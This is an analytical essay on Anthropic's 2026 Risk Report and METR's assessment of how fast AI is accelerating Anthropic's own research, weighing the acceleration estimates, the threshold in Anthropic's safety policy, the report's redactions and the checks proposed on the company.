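Anthropic published its next Risk Report on 14 August, covering the period up to 15 July. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that Anthropic still rated the risk from automated research as "low", but with less confidence, because its best task-based tests had saturated. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, most news coverage led instead with the rating for the risk from misaligned models. The Risk Report also disclosed an unreleased model, called Model 2, that Anthropic did not plan to ship.

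In the public version, Anthropic said that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of ...". METR also read a private version, and *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the two. Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". By METR's calculation, one leading indicator in the private version implied a factor of 1.97. METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative to readers than "less than two".

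Both of Anthropic's statements can be true, because a company whose best estimate is slightly below two can say it hasn't reached two and still think it plausible that it has. But anyone who read only the public statement would have thought the question was settled. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's judgement that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

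Confidentiality is a poor excuse for this difference. Anthropic may have had good reasons to hide the measurements behind its estimate, but a rival can't copy anything from an admission that the factor might exceed two. That admission was also the most useful thing to publish about an early-warning line, because a company should start preparing before it is certain.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low. But METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the early-warning threshold by then. These judgements are compatible because the threshold is supposed to lie well below the point of serious danger.

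Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust could also request an outside review. It had not requested one when thezvi wrote about the report, and he thought it should at least do so next time.

### The autumn system cards

Anthropic continued to publish its estimates in system cards. thezvi reports that the card for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, put the speedup at 1.5 or more. A system card for Haiku, Anthropic's line of smaller models, put it at about 1.7. METR's figure in November was 1.9.

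These three measurements all showed an acceleration, but they are not independent. They come from overlapping data on the same company's models, and the last increase came from adding more unreleased models. "At least 1.5" is a lower limit, so it is consistent with an estimate just below two. But someone who read only the public documents could easily have concluded in September that Anthropic was further from its threshold than its staff had privately thought in August.

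### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November. METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working on it at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

METR saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, past gains in algorithmic efficiency, staff surveys, and records of computing, headcount and spending on AI agents. It also held about 15 interviews. METR considered the two Anthropic researchers it worked with most closely to be the company's best-informed people on measuring acceleration. Working with them helped a great deal, but it also meant that METR learned to interpret the data partly from the company it was assessing. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models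 itself.

Anthropic withheld a few items that it considered too sensitive. Midway through, it also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached any conclusion about the split. One member of METR's team had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work.

Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast in October 2026 as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They had not expected this. Gains in AI usually become harder to find and depend on growth in computing, so a large acceleration would normally require a large increase in something else. Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. The conclusion is somewhat more credible because METR reached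 it against its own expectations.

Press accounts give several different ranges, because METR published several:

| Acceleration factor | What it describes |
|---|---|
| About 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised METR | The judgement of most of the team, using all the evidence |
| 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 | Growth in AECI scores since October 2025, compared with the earlier rate |
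| 1.1 to 2.9 | The same comparison under other analysis choices |
| 1.4 | The comparison with all developers' models included |

Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, writes that the true speedup could be anywhere between 1.3 and 3, but METR only named two values that wouldn't have surprised it and did not say how likely the truth was to lie between them. The 95% interval is a proper confidence interval, but Brinsa points out that it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. It leaves out choices such as which models to include and what distribution of task difficulty to assume. Most of the alternative choices fitted the data about equally well, so a range of 1.1 to 2.9 better reflects what the benchmarks can show.

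### What METR thought had caused it

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Compute still mattered, but if a company triples its training compute every year, the increase helps its models each year and can't explain why they suddenly start to improve faster.

METR guessed that AI caused most of the present acceleration, perhaps 80%. It thought other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025, when the acceleration began. Rodriguez says a hiring spree, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration, but these don't explain why it has lasted so long. Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much of the acceleration was due to AI.

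The interviews help show how AI could have this effect. One researcher said people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, but now tried many more with AI. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. AI mostly assisted people and could not yet make the most important contributions to model training by itself, although researchers described "signs of life".

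The most quoted figure is also the weakest evidence. In informal Slack polls, where staff voted with emoji reactions, those using Anthropic's best internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. The Indian Express reports that this was double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5.

Even if both poll figures were accurate, the company's overall pace would have risen by only 11% in those months, assuming AI speeds up 60% of the work. By the bottleneck formula, a sixfold gain on that part doubles the overall pace, and a twelvefold gain makes it 2.22 times as fast.

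### Whether 1.9 counts as double

METR's estimate that AI caused 80% of the acceleration can mean two things. The pace rose to 1.9 times its old value, an increase of 0.9. If the effects of the different causes add, AI contributed 80% of that increase, or 0.72, so its own factor is 1.72. If the effects multiply, logarithms are the natural way to divide the credit, which gives AI a factor of 1.9^0.8, or 1.67, and everything else a factor of 1.14.

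Here is how AI's own factor changes with the total, if its share stays at 80%:

| Total acceleration | AI's factor by simple shares | AI's factor by logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.24 | 1.23 |
| 1.5 | 1.40 | 1.38 |
| 1.9 | 1.72 | 1.67 |
| 2.0 | 1.80 | 1.74 |
| 2.8 | 2.44 | 2.28 |
| 3.0 | 2.60 | 2.41 |

A company could therefore double its total pace even if AI alone fell well short of doubling it. For AI's own factor to reach 2, the total factor would have to be 2.25 by simple shares or 2.38 by logarithms.

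Anthropic's policy is fairly clear that the total has to double and that it must be plausible that automated research is substantially responsible. An estimated share of 80% easily meets the second condition, even if the true share is only 60%. But a reader who took "a doubling due to AI" to mean that AI's own factor must reach two would set a much higher bar without noticing.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, applies the policy's threshold to the total and concludes that Anthropic has already crossed it. She works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version. By her summary, the threshold is met if Anthropic observes *or expects* progress at twice the earlier pace. The difference between 1.9 and 2 therefore matters less, because a company that is at 1.9 and still speeding up should expect to reach 2.

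If we treat METR's 95% interval as a range of probabilities, the total has roughly a 40% chance of exceeding 2. AI's own factor has about a 13% to 20% chance of exceeding 2, depending on the method. The sample rule given earlier triggers at a 20% chance, so Anthropic would clearly have crossed the threshold if the rule applied to the total, but would be at or just below it if the rule applied to AI's factor alone.

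Two details make the comparison with the policy less exact:

- **The dates differ.** The factor of 1.9 describes the whole period since October 2025, while the 80% describes October 2026. If AI caused only 60% of the extra progress over the full year, its own factor for that year was 1.54 by simple shares. By October it was probably higher.
- **The baselines differ.** METR compared the new pace with the average from March 2024 to October 2025. Anthropic's policy uses the fastest extended pace that it achieved without much help from AI. If that was 10% above METR's baseline, the factor falls from 1.9 to 1.73.

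The public evidence isn't enough to show that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by October, but Anthropic couldn't rule it out. It should have acted as though it had and put its planned precautions in place. That work would still be useful even if Anthropic turned out not to have crossed the threshold.

### What the unreleased models change

The unreleased models behind the recent acceleration, which METR calls Models 2, 3 and 4, finished training in July, August to September, and September to October, respectively. thezvi thinks that, given these models, progress can't be described as a single step up at Mythos with the same rate before and after it. He accepts that someone who looked only at public models could make a case for that description.

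A simple comparison shows why the later models matter so much. Suppose that in one case Anthropic gained a four-month lead over its old trend in April 2026 and then returned to the old pace. In the other case, its pace doubled in October 2025:

| Date | Lead over the old trend after a single jump | Lead if the pace doubled |
|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | 4 months | 6 months |
| July 2026 | 4 months | 9 months |
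| October 2026 | 4 months | 12 months |

If a typical error in one model's score equals two months of progress, the April result can't distinguish the two cases, but the October result can. An outsider who has no results after July has to wait for Anthropic to release its newer models, and by then its staff may have been using them for months.

METR dated each model by when it became available to most of Anthropic's employees. This puts released and unreleased models on one timeline and avoids the false acceleration that appears when a company shortens the delay before release. That is also when a model could start to help with the next one.

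The comparison has to include unreleased models from both periods, however. If a company adds them only to the recent period, it may count strong recent models while omitting equally advanced earlier ones. METR identified one unreleased model from 2022, so it did look for earlier ones. But outsiders can't verify that the old and new records are equally complete.

### Other explanations for the same scores

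Epoch AI's public data still shows a fairly steady trend across the industry. Record-setting models have gained about 14 points a year since September 2024, and GPT-6 Astra scored within a point of the forecast. This doesn't contradict METR, because one company can accelerate while the industry's best models keep improving at the same rate. Anthropic may have been catching up, or its strongest models may be missing from the public data. Other companies have unreleased models too, so the public trend could also understate their progress.

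The factor of 1.4 is harder to dismiss. METR got this figure by including models from all developers, and considered two explanations for the difference. Anthropic's earlier scores may understate the progress it was making, in which case 1.4 is probably closer to the truth. Or Anthropic may tune its models less closely to benchmarks than its rivals do, in which case including them distorts the comparison. The published evidence doesn't show which explanation is right. If the factor is 1.4, Anthropic would be well below its threshold.

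METR also acknowledged that Anthropic's progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. If Anthropic's normal pace was 20% faster than METR's baseline, the factor of 1.9 falls to 1.58. Its models would still be improving faster than before, but part of the speedup would be a return to its normal pace.

The tasks are another source of doubt, because AECI combines benchmarks made up mostly of tasks that software or another model can grade. METR limited its conclusion to "well-specified" tasks and was unsure how far the gains extended to messier work. In Naam's comparison, time horizons based on benchmarks were more than 30 times as long as those for real work at Google and OpenAI. Marcus has also pointed out that models that do well at a 50% success rate may still fall far short at 95%.

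These objections are stronger against claims about what the models can do than against the acceleration factor. If benchmark results always exaggerated real ability thirtyfold, they would still show correctly whether ability was growing twice as fast. The factor would be too high only if the exaggeration was growing, which could easily happen if developers concentrated their training on tasks that a computer can check. The factor could also be too low. METR noted that AECI growth had sometimes understated growth in real-world effects, and that Anthropic's benchmarks were increasingly saturated, which can hide improvement among the strongest models.

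The last dispute is about what caused the acceleration. The economists Naam cites attributed much of it to faster growth in spending and other inputs, and one of METR's interviewees chose hiring as the biggest factor. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, suggests that AI progress has also become easier, for example because reinforcement learning works so well. If so, part of the speedup would have happened with the same researchers and no AI help.

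METR's attribution is still the best available, but the published version leaves out much of the reasoning behind it. "More than half" is a considerably safer claim than "80%".

### Whether the pace will keep rising

METR saw no sign that shortages of data, computing or new ideas would stop progress over the next twelve months, so it thought there was a significant risk of further acceleration. It was not confident in this assessment, because its view of the possible bottlenecks had changed several times as it received more information. Anthropic redacted the details.

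In July, METR's *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) listed ways in which an acceleration might fizzle out. For example, a company could run short of data, or of computing power for training and experiments. AI could also become very good at AI research without improving as much at other things. METR did not find the evidence for any of these overwhelming and could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

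Davidson divides the feedback loop into three stages, and thinks Anthropic's results are stronger evidence about some than others:

1. Better AI supplies more research labour. This seems to be happening much faster than he had expected.
2. More labour produces more research effort overall, unless computing for experiments holds it back. A doubling without such a shortage counts against the strictest bottleneck theories, but a shortage could still appear later.
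3. More research effort produces better AI. If some of the recent gains came because progress had become easier, effort at this stage achieves more than he had thought.

He concludes that AI is likely to automate AI research sooner than he had believed, and makes a smaller change to his estimate of how likely runaway progress is after that. He also argues that sceptics who accept the speedup but deny that AI labour caused it must still change their minds, because they have to believe that research effort now brings larger gains.

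That argument is good but incomplete, because those larger gains may not last. If a new training method makes progress easy for a year and researchers then use up the obvious improvements, the third stage will weaken again. Cotra's warning that a simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year applies only if the acceleration compounds, and one year of unusually fast progress can't show that it will.

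### Anthropic's response

Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder in charge of its Responsible Scaling Policy, replied to METR on the day it published and wrote that many of its conclusions matched his own. According to ETV Bharat, he accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but thought Anthropic had made the right decision. He argued that the details of what was driving the speedup were commercially sensitive and could give other companies "a roadmap" for going faster.

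The second reason is a serious one. If a certain way of using AI really has doubled a company's pace, publishing it could speed up the whole industry and leave less time for safety work. But Anthropic's redactions to METR's report of about 100 pages were extensive. They removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress and forecasts. METR could say where a redaction affected its conclusions, but not what had been redacted.

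Anthropic also had a commercial interest in how the public understood these findings, because it was preparing to sell shares. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that it planned to go public later in November, in what could be the largest offering ever. Rapid progress might attract investors, but a crossed safety threshold might worry them. According to Cotra, Anthropic said in its prospectus that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. This is more open than its August statement, but companies have good legal reasons to warn investors about anything that might happen, so it is only modest evidence that Anthropic's own estimate had changed.

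Some checks would not require Anthropic to publish its methods. A second evaluator with no ties to METR could read the full report and say whether the evidence supports the report's conclusions. thezvi prefers Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena the company, which would put the evidence before people Anthropic did not choose.

McCandlish said Anthropic would publish its own analysis "in the coming weeks", including where it stood against its policy and what it was doing to strengthen its safety and security. To answer METR's main criticism, that analysis would have to include a range for the acceleration and the probability that the acceleration exceeds a factor of two. It should also name the models and dates used for the baseline, and give AI's share separately for late 2025 and October 2026. Anthropic could publish all of this without revealing to competitors how to build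 a better model.
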